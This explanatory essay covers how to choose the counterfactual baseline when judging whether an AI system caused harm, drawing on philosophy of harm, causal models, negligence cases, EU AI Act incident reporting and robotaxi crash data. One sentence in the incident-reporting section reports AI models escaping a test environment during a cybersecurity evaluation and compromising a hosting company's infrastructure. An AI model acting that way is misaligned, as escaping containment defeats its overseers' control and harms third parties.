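# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when judging whether an AI caused harm

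## What a counterfactual baseline is and why every finding of harm needs one

A counterfactual baseline is the alternative course of events that someone compares with what actually happened to decide whether an action caused harm. In a clinical trial, the control group provides the baseline. A court uses one when it asks whether an injury would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct. Any claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system harmed somebody depends on the same kind of comparison. The choice of baseline is unusually open with AI, because someone who used a chatbot might otherwise have used a search engine, talked to a friend, asked a nurse or consulted nobody, and each of these would have led to a different outcome.

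In an invented case, a man comes home from an eleven-hour flight with a sore, swollen calf. At ten that night he texts a language-model health assistant that his calf hurts and asks whether he should worry. The assistant replies that he has probably strained a muscle and should see a doctor if the pain lasts a week. He goes to bed. The pain comes from a blood clot in a deep vein, and two days later part of the clot reaches his lungs. He survives with permanent damage.

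People can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the assistant harmed him, because the question has no answer until somebody names the alternative to the assistant's advice. Suppose that without the assistant he would have taken a painkiller and gone to bed. The clot would still have reached his lungs, so the advice made no difference. A neighbor with no medical training, reading the same message, might well have guessed a strain too. A triage nurse would have asked about swelling and recent travel and sent him to hospital that night, where drugs would probably have prevented the damage. Compared with the nurse's advice, the assistant's left him worse off.

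### Four baselines

Four baselines cover most of what people mean in such disputes. The no-AI baseline is what would have happened had the AI not been available, including whatever people would have used instead. The matched-human baseline is what an ordinary person would have done with the AI's information, channel, time and permissions, which here means one text message and no sight of the leg. The professional baseline is what a competent, qualified practitioner of the task would have done. The ideal-agent baseline is what the best conduct achievable in the situation would have produced. For the man with the clot, that is perhaps two well-chosen questions and a taxi to the hospital within minutes. The comparator is the person or system imagined in the AI's place under a given baseline.

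### Better off without it

The most widely held account of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an act harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) states this more formally, saying that an event is harmful overall for a person if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur.

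A simpler test that compares a person's condition before and after the act, without a counterfactual, can count help as harm. Immerman shows this in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* with a patient whose disease is getting steadily worse. A doctor's treatment slows the decline, but the patient still feels worse afterwards than before, so the test would count the treatment as a harm. The test fails because it doesn't separate the effects of the treatment from those of the disease. A good baseline holds outside factors constant, as medical researchers do when they compare treated patients with untreated ones. The man in the invented case already had a clot in his leg when he sent his text, so a sensible baseline includes the clot.

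Most people who accept the account agree on that much. The difficulty is with the words "without it". The philosopher Alastair Norcross has argued for two decades that they do not pick out any one alternative. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) presents his argument in order to resist it, and distinguishes three readings. "Without the act" might mean that the agent was present but did nothing, that the agent was never there, or that we should look to the closest possible world, the one most like ours except that the act does not occur.

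Norcross tests the readings with a case in which a woman sits at a desk with a hundred buttons. If she presses none, a stranger will suffer agony. Button 99 reduces the agony very slightly, button 98 a little more, and so on down to button 0, which spares him entirely. She presses 99. Had she done nothing, he would have suffered slightly more, so on the first reading she benefited him. Norcross finds this absurd, since she could just as easily have pressed 0. Eggleston accepts that she benefited him, but adds that benefiting someone in this minimal sense does her no credit.

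The closest-world reading does worse. In a case that Immerman traces to Norcross's *Harming In Context* (2005), the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a man who has annoyed him. Without his anger-management classes, Knight would have dismembered the man, so on this reading the choking does no harm. Even Eggleston gives up this reading, because it makes a vicious act look better the more vicious the agent is. The same problem arises with language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. The likeliest alternative to one bad answer may be another bad answer, so a reviewer who used it as the baseline would be most lenient with the least reliable model.

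The two remaining readings can also contradict each other. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, adds a second person to the button case, who leaves on seeing the woman at the controls but would have pressed 0 if she had never been there. Her press of button 99 therefore helped the victim compared with her sitting idle, but harmed him compared with her absence. The same can easily happen with an AI product. If the health assistant had been installed but had failed to reply, the man might have just gone to sleep. His insurer might have kept a nurse on the phone line if it had never bought the assistant.

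Norcross concludes that an act harms someone if it leaves that person worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and that the context of the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate. In his example, a father's will leaves his son half of the estate. Without a will the son would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. When people are discussing the son's plans to invest the whole estate, they can truly say that the will harmed him, but when they are discussing how he treated his father, they can truly say that it benefited him.

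### Harm relative to a stated default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into mathematics. They replaced "without it" with a default action, which whoever asks the question has to state. The calculation also needs a causal model of how actions lead to outcomes, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person affected. Where utility depends only on the outcome, the harm that an act caused is

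harm = Σ P(y\* | what actually happened) × max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}

y is the outcome that occurred, and the sum runs over every outcome y\* that might have followed the default action. U is utility, and P is the probability of y\* given what is known about the actual case. The "max" sets a term to zero wherever the default would have turned out no better, so a gain in one possibility cannot cancel a loss in another. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Averaged over all outcomes, benefit minus harm equals the act's expected utility minus the default's.

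Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. The survival rate is the same for both, so we can't distinguish the treatments by counting deaths.

The formula can distinguish between two treatments that save the same net number of lives. In an example with 1,000 patients, survival counts as 1, death counts as 0, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 saves 300 patients who would have died and kills nobody. Treatment 2 saves 400 who would have died but kills 200, half of whom would have lived untreated. Both treatments save a net 300 lives, but treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero, while treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 because 100 of the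 1,000 patients die who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues think this captures why doctors prefer treatment 1.

That difference can disappear under a different default. The table shows what share of all patients die but would have lived under the default. The figures are calculated from Richens and colleagues' model, in which the allergy, resistance to treatment 1 and the ability to recover without treatment are independent.

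| What the doctor gave | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

The two treatments are equally harmful when measured against each other. By this measure, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who could not have recovered unaided, resist treatment 1 and are not allergic to treatment 2 (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8).

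The choice of baseline matters even more when judging a single death. Suppose a patient received treatment 1 and died. The probability of necessity is the chance that a harm which occurred would not have occurred under the baseline. With no treatment as the baseline, that chance is zero, because treatment 1 never kills. With treatment 2 as the baseline, it is 80%, because four patients in five have no allergy.

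Richens and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the default, but they point out that ordinary questions usually imply one. If a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 gives a patient nothing and the patient dies, the natural default is treatment 1. In the paper's model, that treatment would have given this patient a 60% chance of living, so the omission was harmful. If a passer-by with no duty of care does the same, with the same result, the natural default is no treatment. The harm is then zero because the default is what the passer-by actually did.

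Cases like the doctor's make it hard to settle on one baseline for every purpose. Immerman argues that the baseline should be neutral, and proposes that you harm people if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, object that the proposal fails when an agent does several things at once. The proposal also seems to clear the doctor, whose fault was doing nothing. Later technical work has kept the baseline as an explicit input. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define the expected harm of an AI's decision only with respect to a second, baseline decision.

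### Harm relative to a default level of well-being

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default utility as the baseline, rather than a default action. This is a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. On their definition, an act harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and performing the act instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one.

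They illustrate it with a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, the default is the waiter's income with a tip, so the customer did harm. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the customer did no harm, even though the causes and utilities are the same, because the default is different. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows what people are arguing about. For example, two people who disagree over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanizing them may agree about every consequence and differ only on the default.

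In one of their cases, an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than people do misses an operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may both accept that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. The family compares the death with that outcome. The hospital answers that using the system is the best policy, and that the comparison should include only outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Examining the scan again would not settle their disagreement about which baseline to use.

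Other disputes are about which alternatives to count. Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds. The system's standard gives a driver ten seconds to take over, so the self-driving car steers into the safety fence without alerting Bob, its driver, and injures him. The manufacturer counts two options, the fence or a worse collision, and can admit that hitting the fence harmed Bob while arguing that it was justified. Bob counts a third option, an alert, after which he says he would have swerved around the stationary car unhurt. If he is right, the manufacturer can no longer justify the harm this way. Beckers and colleagues do not settle the dispute, but their model shows that it is about whether alerting Bob was an option, which a court can investigate.

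The two teams disagree about whether a default action can serve as the baseline. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes a medicine that sets off a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default is the act that the guidelines recommend, the doctor's act is compared with itself and no harm is found, although the doctor plainly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and need not be the morally preferable act. If the default is no treatment, the comparison does show harm. The reply is sound, but the objection is still a useful warning, because an inquiry that takes an AI system's approved behavior as its baseline will find no harm whenever the system behaves as approved, however badly things turn out.

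### Does this make harm a matter of choice?

Eggleston objects to letting the verdict depend on which alternative the act is compared with, because people need a definite answer when they use the idea of harm in tort law and everyday life. On Norcross's view someone could say, without error, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." To Eggleston this sounds simply false. Whether an act harmed someone should depend on the act and its effects, and hardly at all on who is discussing it. This is also a practical problem in disputes over AI products, since the developer and the claimant will each favor a baseline that supports their own case.

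A reviewer who judges harm without naming a baseline has still used one, and nobody else can check it. Eggleston defends two baselines, one in which the agent does nothing and one in which the agent is absent, and declines to rank them. But Norcross's button case with the second person shows that they can give opposite verdicts on the same act. Richens and colleagues compare the question "was it harmful?" with "was the treatment effective?", which also sounds complete but can't be answered without specifying what the treatment is being compared with.

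Having to choose a baseline does not make every finding of harm arbitrary. Norcross observes that if he pokes Eggleston in the eye with a sharp stick, almost any conversation about it will supply an alternative on which Eggleston is better off. Stating the baseline in the finding also removes most of the oddity that troubles Eggleston, because "The advice left him worse off than a triage nurse would have" does not become false the next day when the conversation has moved on. Eggleston's objection is strong against letting the alternative vary with whatever the speakers have in mind, but much weaker against stating it.

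Even with a stated baseline, the question of whether harm occurred may have no yes-or-no answer. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard treatment of counterfactuals leaves the value of any event for a person wildly indeterminate. Adam Wingårdh goes further in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), arguing that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor untrue that the victim would have been better off. Using probabilities eases the difficulty somewhat. Perhaps nobody can say that the man with the clot would have escaped injury had he reached the hospital that night, but a doctor can estimate how likely that was, and the formula of Richens and colleagues requires only that estimate.

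None of this work supplies a method for choosing a baseline. Beckers and colleagues decline to give a general recipe for the default, and Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the practitioner. Norcross does separate three disagreements that are easy to confuse. People may differ about what would have happened, about how good or bad the outcomes were, or about what they could reasonably have expected of the agent. If someone rescues seven people from a burning building and could have saved ten at greater risk, two observers may agree on every fact and every value and still disagree about whether the rescuer did well. More evidence of what happened helps with the first kind of disagreement but will not resolve the third, which is about the baseline.

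## Deciding which question the inquiry must answer

The question "did the AI cause harm?" usually stands for several questions that need different baselines. In the invented case of the man with the clot, his lawyer wants compensation for him. The company that built the assistant wants to know what to fix, a regulator wants to know whether other users are in danger, and the insurer that paid for the assistant wants to know whether its customers are better off with it.

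The least demanding question is whether the conduct contributed to the outcome, regardless of fault. A doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with no known allergy contributes to the resulting allergic reaction, even if the prescription was sensible. The baseline for this question is the same course of events without the conduct. If the conduct is the AI's whole involvement, this is the no-AI baseline.

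Whether the conduct fell below the required standard is a separate question that does not depend on the outcome. To answer it, the inquiry compares the assistant's reply with the one a qualified professional, or an ordinary person in the same position, would have given. If a competent adviser would have asked about swelling and recent travel, telling the man to wait a week was careless, and it would have been just as careless if the pain had come from a strain.

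Carelessness often doesn't change the outcome, so a court that finds a defendant careless must also decide whether the carelessness made a difference. To do this, it imagines the same defendant doing the same job with adequate care. A product defect claim concerns the product itself, not anyone's care in making it, and the usual comparison is with a safer design or with the safety that people are entitled to expect.

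Someone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to compare the total harm with and without it. Suppose 20 callers to a health service used to die each year because its nurses missed serious conditions, and with an AI triage tool 12 die. Five of those 12 would have lived under the old system, because the nurses would have recognized their symptoms. The other seven would have died either way, so the tool saved 13 of the 20 who would have died without it. The service is right to keep the tool, but the families of the five can still truthfully say that their relatives would be alive without it.

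An incident reviewer who wants to know what to change has the widest scope. The reviewer can recommend an improvement that nobody had a duty to make, even if it would not have helped the person who was hurt.

### The steps of a negligence claim

Negligence is the branch of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that deals with harm caused by carelessness. The claimant normally has to prove each step of the claim.

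The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, as a hospital does to the patients it takes on. The defendant must have breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of someone in the defendant's position. The claimant must have suffered damage of a kind the law compensates, and the breach must have been a but-for cause of it, meaning that the damage would not have occurred without the breach. Finally, the damage must not be too remote. It must be of a foreseeable type and fall within the risks the duty existed to guard against.

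The last requirement explains why a but-for cause is not enough. In *South Australia Asset Management v York Montague*, the English judge Lord Hoffmann imagined a mountaineer who asks a doctor to check his knee before a climb. The doctor examines it carelessly and pronounces it fit. The mountaineer goes on the climb and is injured in a way unrelated to his knee. He would have stayed at home if he had known the knee's true condition, so the careless examination was a but-for cause of the injury. The doctor is still not liable, because the duty existed to protect the mountaineer from a failing knee.

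English judges reasoned the same way in *Andrews v Waddingham* (2006). A man moved his pension into an annuity after his advisers gave him wrong information about a statutory scheme that protected investors if the insurer became insolvent. With correct information, he would have chosen a different annuity. But the insurer stayed solvent, and he lost money because unguaranteed bonuses fell. The advisers were not liable for that loss. The same issue would arise if a chatbot gave someone wrong information about deposit insurance and that person then lost money because share prices fell.

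AI also complicates the question of whose conduct is being judged. Nobody can sue a language model, so the claimant must find a breach by a person or an organization, such as a developer who skipped a test or a hospital that ignored a warning. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, the legal scholar Daria Kim (2023) prefers to call such harm "AI-mediated" instead of "AI-caused." Kim thinks liability is hard to assign mainly because the causal path from human conduct to harm often runs through many parties.

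This matters for the baseline because the system's bad answer and the developer's breach are different events. Suppose the developer of the health assistant carelessly skipped its usual tests on messages about leg pain, but those tests contained no case involving a recent flight. The bad answer may have been a but-for cause of the man's injury, but skipping the tests was not, because if the developer had run them, it would have found nothing wrong and released the same model.

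Similar reasoning helped the shipowners in *The Empire Jamaica* (1955). They had sent their ship to sea without properly licensed officers, and it collided with another vessel after the man navigating fell asleep. He was generally competent, and having a license would not have prevented him from falling asleep.

### Taking away only the breach

In a negligence claim, the but-for test removes only the breach and assumes that the defendant was present and did the job properly. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe this method in *Causation in the Law* as building a parallel series of events in which the defendant acted lawfully. Norcross's two conflicting readings of "without the act", in which the agent is idle or absent, are therefore both wrong for such a claim.

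The standard example is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968). At about eight in the morning on 1 January 1966, three night watchmen came to the casualty department of a London hospital. They had been vomiting since drinking tea at about five. A nurse telephoned the doctor on duty, who sent them home without seeing them and advised them to contact their own doctors. One of the three, Mr. Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning at around one that afternoon, and his widow sued.

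The judge found that the hospital had breached its standard of care, because the doctor should have seen and admitted Barnett. He then considered what would have happened if the doctor had done so. The hospital would have had to examine Barnett, discover the arsenic and obtain the antidote, and there was little or no chance of doing all that in time to save him. The widow's claim failed because the breach had not caused his death.

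The judge imagined an ordinary hospital for his comparison. He corrected the one thing that had gone wrong and left the normal delays in place. Under an ideal-agent baseline, in which a doctor diagnosed arsenic poisoning instantly and had the antidote ready, Barnett might have lived, and the judge could have found that the hospital's negligence caused his death.

Suppose the hospital has replaced the telephone call with an AI triage tool. At eight in the morning a watchman types that he has been vomiting for three hours since drinking a cup of tea. A competent service would bring him in, but the tool tells him to rest and see his own doctor, and he dies at one o'clock. If a court treats that reply as a breach by the hospital, the rest of the reasoning still applies. A correct reply at eight would have come too late to save him, so the wrong reply made no difference to whether he died.

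The finding can reverse if we add that a nurse answered the telephone all night before the hospital bought the tool, which takes messages only from eight. Without the tool, the watchman would have called the nurse at five and been treated three hours earlier, which we can suppose was soon enough to save him. So "the AI caused his death" is true under the no-AI baseline but false under a baseline that keeps the tool and corrects only its answer, because he would still have died.

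A good lawyer for his widow would instead allege that the hospital was careless to close its night line without replacing it. If the court agreed, the lawful alternative would include a nurse on the telephone at five, and the widow would succeed on causation. The baseline in a negligence case therefore depends on what the claimant says the defendant did wrong. A reviewer who writes only that "the triage system failed" has not said enough to set the baseline.

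The same method deals with the objection by Beckers and colleagues that a baseline taken from the guidelines never shows harm by a doctor who follows them. That result is acceptable in a negligence claim, because a doctor who met the standard committed no breach for the court to remove in the counterfactual. The patient may still have been harmed, since the court has found only that this defendant owes no damages.

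A hospital may still need to change its practice after a finding of no causation, because the next patient whom the doctor declines to see may have something treatable. An incident reviewer in Barnett's case could sensibly recommend that a doctor see every patient who arrives vomiting, even though this would not have saved Barnett.

### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when each of two causes is enough to produce the harm. Suppose a lender runs two AI credit checks from different vendors and refuses anyone whom either of them flags. Both wrongly flag the same applicant, and the lender refuses her. If either check had cleared her, the lender would still have refused her because of the other, so neither flag is a but-for cause and each vendor can blame the other. Philosophers call this overdetermination. American courts faced it long ago in cases where two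 fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed, and they have generally treated each fire as a cause.

The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985, building on Hart and Honoré, gives this result. Under the test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the outcome. Her application, the first flag and the lender's rule of refusing anyone with a flag together guarantee a refusal. Without the first flag, the other two conditions do not, so that flag was necessary to the set and counts as a cause. The second flag counts for the same reason, in a set that contains it instead of the first.

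If the lender had closed the file after the first flag without running the second check, only the first flag would be a cause, because there would have been no second flag. The but-for test would still clear the first vendor if the second check would have flagged her too.

The NESS test establishes that the first flag contributed to the refusal. But the applicant would have lost the loan even without that flag, so on the counterfactual comparative account, that flag alone did her no harm. An inquiry can accept both statements if it says which question each one answers. It can also ask whether the flags together harmed her, since she would have had the loan if neither vendor had made a mistake.

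NESS is easiest to use where strict rules connect the conditions to the outcome, as in the lender's policy. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot's advice. The man with the clot read that he had probably strained a muscle and went to bed, but another man might have read the same words and gone to hospital. Nobody can list the conditions that together guaranteed his decision. In such cases, it is usually more useful to estimate how the advice changed the chances of the outcome.

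Omissions cause a different problem because too many of them pass the but-for test. The man would also have escaped injury if his airline had texted every passenger about blood clots, or if a friend had happened to call and ask about his leg. Courts narrow the list by asking who had a duty to act, so they consider duty before causation.

Two omissions can also each make the other seem to have made no difference. In a textbook example, a garage fails to repair a car's brakes and the driver never presses the pedal. Correcting either failure alone would not have prevented the crash. Wright argues that the driver's failure caused it, because the driver never tried to use the brakes. Not everyone accepts this, and similar cases involving AI are likely to be common. For example, a monitoring tool fails to raise an alarm on a ward where the staff have muted its alarms. The vendor will say that the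 staff would not have heard an alarm anyway, and the hospital will say that muting the alarms made no difference because the tool never raised one.

When another person acts later, the but-for test tends to count too many earlier acts as causes. If a careless driver injures a pedestrian and the ambulance crashes on the way to hospital, the test makes the driver a cause of any injuries from the crash, because the pedestrian would not otherwise have been in the ambulance. English courts limit liability by asking how foreseeable the later act was, and an unforeseeable or grossly careless act can break the chain of causation. In *Robinson v Post Office* (1974), a man hurt at work was given an anti-tetanus injection, and nine days later a reaction to the serum damaged his brain. The way the doctor gave the injection made no difference, because no test the doctor could have run would have revealed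 the danger within a reasonable time. The employer's negligence was a but-for cause of the brain damage, because the man would not have needed the injection without the accident.

A doctor who follows a diagnostic tool's advice is doing what the tool's makers hoped, so a vendor will find it hard to argue that the doctor's decision was an unforeseeable break in the chain of causation. That argument is much stronger if the doctor ignored a clear warning or used the tool for something its instructions ruled out.

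### The causal link in incident-reporting rules

People who have to report AI incidents face a causal question before any court does. Article 73 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires the providers of high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Union amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

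- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and at most 15 days after it learns of the incident. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within ten days at most. For disruptions of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days. The July amendments postponed many other duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, and the reporting duties are in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. The timeline in Digital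 Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists them as in force from 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) supplies the baseline that the phrases "leads to" and "causal link" leave unspecified. Under the draft, a malfunction or other incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The provider must therefore imagine the same AI system without the malfunction. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), gives the test as "but for the AI system", which would make the baseline a situation without the system.

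The two wordings can lead to opposite findings. Suppose an AI system monitoring a gas network misses a small leak, and the resulting explosion kills a worker. If the system had flagged the leak, engineers would have had an 80% chance of closing the valve in time. Without the system, inspectors would have had a 5% chance of noticing the leak, so the chance of preventing the explosion would have been 4% (0.05 × 0.8). The inquiry would therefore find that the malfunction caused the death, because the worker would probably have lived if the system had flagged the leak, but that having the system did not, because he would almost certainly have died without it.

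The Commission's wording suits its purpose better, because a regulator needs to know when a safety system misses what it is supposed to catch, even if people would have missed it too. But this wording also has a gap, since a system can work as intended and still leave people worse off than before.

The phrase "in its concrete form" refers to the harm as it actually happened, so a malfunction that brought a death forward by a day could count as causing that death. The more precisely someone describes the harm, the more events count as necessary for it.

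The European Commission reads "indirectly" broadly. Its examples include a system that misreads a medical image, leading a physician to choose the wrong treatment, and a credit scoring system that wrongly marks a person as unreliable, leading a lender to refuse a loan. Such incidents are reportable despite the later human decision, although the draft excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. The medical example has limited reach, because for AI systems that are themselves medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations.

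The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses a broader definition, which the Commission reproduces in a footnote. It defines an AI incident as any event or chain of events in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The list of harms resembles the one in the AI Act, but the harm need not be serious. Because use alone can be enough, the definition includes harm from a system that worked as its makers intended. In such a case, the natural comparison is with what would have happened if the system had not been used. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could have led to harm but did not.

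None of these definitions mentions the standard of care. A provider that tested its gas monitor thoroughly must still report the explosion if the monitor failed in a way that nobody could have predicted. The Commission's draft lists "misclassifications" among its examples of incidents or malfunctions without requiring that the error rate exceed what the provider had promised. Conversely, a provider that skipped its tests has nothing to report under Article 73 if no serious harm follows.

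The threshold is low because the first purpose the Commission gives for reporting is to warn authorities of harmful patterns early enough for them to act. A provider that waited until it knew whether the engineers could have closed the valve would often miss the deadline, and the Act lets it send an incomplete report first and investigate afterwards. The Commission also names accountability as a purpose, so a report may well lead to a case against the provider. But in the report, the provider says only that the system probably played a part. Deciding whether anyone was at fault requires a different comparison, and the 15-day deadline does not apply to it.

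The duty to report an event also doesn't depend closely on how alarming it was. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act made this incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

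### Matching the question to the baseline

The easiest way to identify the question an inquiry must answer is to ask how people will use the answer. If they will use it to decide who pays, the inquiry needs to compare what happened with what would have happened without the breach and with everything else unchanged, even when the public argument is about whether people were better off before the AI arrived. If they will use it to decide whether to keep the system, one person's injury is not enough to decide the matter, however clear the causal link. Many inquiries have to answer more than one of these questions and should report a separate finding for each.

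| Question | Baseline | Typical user |
|---|---|---|
| Did the conduct contribute to the outcome? | The same events without that conduct, or the NESS test where causes overlap | Accident investigator |
| Did the conduct fall below the required standard? | Professional or matched-human baseline, applied to the conduct and not the outcome | Court or professional regulator |
| Did the shortfall make the difference? | The same defendant, present and acting properly | Court or liability insurer |
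| Was the product defective? | A safer design, or the safety people are entitled to expect | Court in a product liability claim |
| Must the provider report the event under Article 73? | The same events without the incident or malfunction | Provider or market surveillance authority |
| Is deployment beneficial overall? | No-AI baseline, across everyone affected | Hospital, purchaser or policymaker |
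| What should be changed? | Ideal-agent baseline, limited to changes that are achievable | Incident reviewer or developer |

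## Comparing with what would have happened without the AI

The strongest argument for the no-AI baseline is that it measures the difference deployment makes. A hospital considering buying a triage tool can choose between having the tool and not having it. If fewer patients die with the tool, rejecting it because a specialist would do better leads to more deaths, unless the hospital can supply the specialist.

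An impressive system can also count as harmful under this baseline. A legal chatbot may give better answers than most people's friends would and still leave its users worse off, if it draws them away from a free law center that would have advised them better.

In driving, this approach is called "positive risk balance". A German ethics commission concluded in 2017 that authorities should not license automated vehicles unless they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), by the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, traces the approach to that commission and makes the fullest case against relying on this comparison alone.

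### Working out what people would have done instead

When an AI service disappears, its users do something else, and the baseline has to include how that turns out. An analyst can list the alternatives, estimate what share of users would have chosen each one, and estimate how often those users would have come to harm. The baseline is the weighted average:

baseline harm rate = Σ (share choosing the alternative) × (their rate of harm with it)

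Suppose that in each of two towns, 1,000 people with a blood clot in the leg text the health assistant, and 150 people in each town suffer a serious injury. Only the second town has a free telephone line staffed by nurses. These figures are invented.

| What users would have done | Rate of serious injury | Share in first town | Share in second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a search engine | 20% | 40% | 10% |
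| Asked a friend | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Asked a nurse or doctor | 5% | 10% | 70% |
| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| **Injuries per 1,000 without the assistant** | | **225** | **110** |

The assistant gives the same answers in both towns. In the first it prevents 75 injuries, for a relative risk of 0.67 (150 ÷ 225), and in the second it adds 40, for a relative risk of 1.36. Some people are worse off even in the first town. The 100 who would have asked a nurse or doctor suffer 15 injuries instead of five if the assistant serves them no better than anyone else.

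Both inputs are hard to estimate. Users may overstate how often they would have called a doctor. Records from before the launch help show what people do without the assistant, and so do outages, although someone who expects the service back in an hour may wait. People who call a nurse also tend to have worse symptoms than people who do nothing, so the harm rates among past callers may not apply to the assistant's users. A randomized trial avoids much of this guesswork.

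### Robotaxis and human drivers

Some of the best data for this comparison come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compares the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024.

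The main difficulty was that the two sets of crash records didn't match. Federal rules made companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. People are generally required to report only crashes that cause an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often don't report those either. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported.

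Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' written accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. They aimed to ignore the company name on the car and its expensive sensors, which a light bump can ruin. They always counted a deployed airbag as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where no two did.

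Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and crashes with a person driving left 736 crashes from all companies. The researchers judged 22% of these reportable or possibly reportable, counting the uncertain cases against the companies. These judgments are subjective, but a rough check supports them. Police involvement appeared in the records for 68% of the crashes coded as reportable and 16% of those coded as not reportable.

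Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the comparison of rates covers Waymo alone. It leaves out freeways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
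| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The Austin figure rests on two crashes and means very little.

The gap between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate is smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, mainly because the human rate in San Francisco is only about half as high. Waymo's rate is also somewhat higher there. Part of the difference between the cities may come from how crashes are reported. Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that do as little as $300 of damage, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller gap may reflect inconsistent reporting. The human figure for San Francisco also includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself.

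Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix, and the human drivers' miles were spread differently across cities, but adjusting for this barely changes the 68% figure. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each area at that area's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

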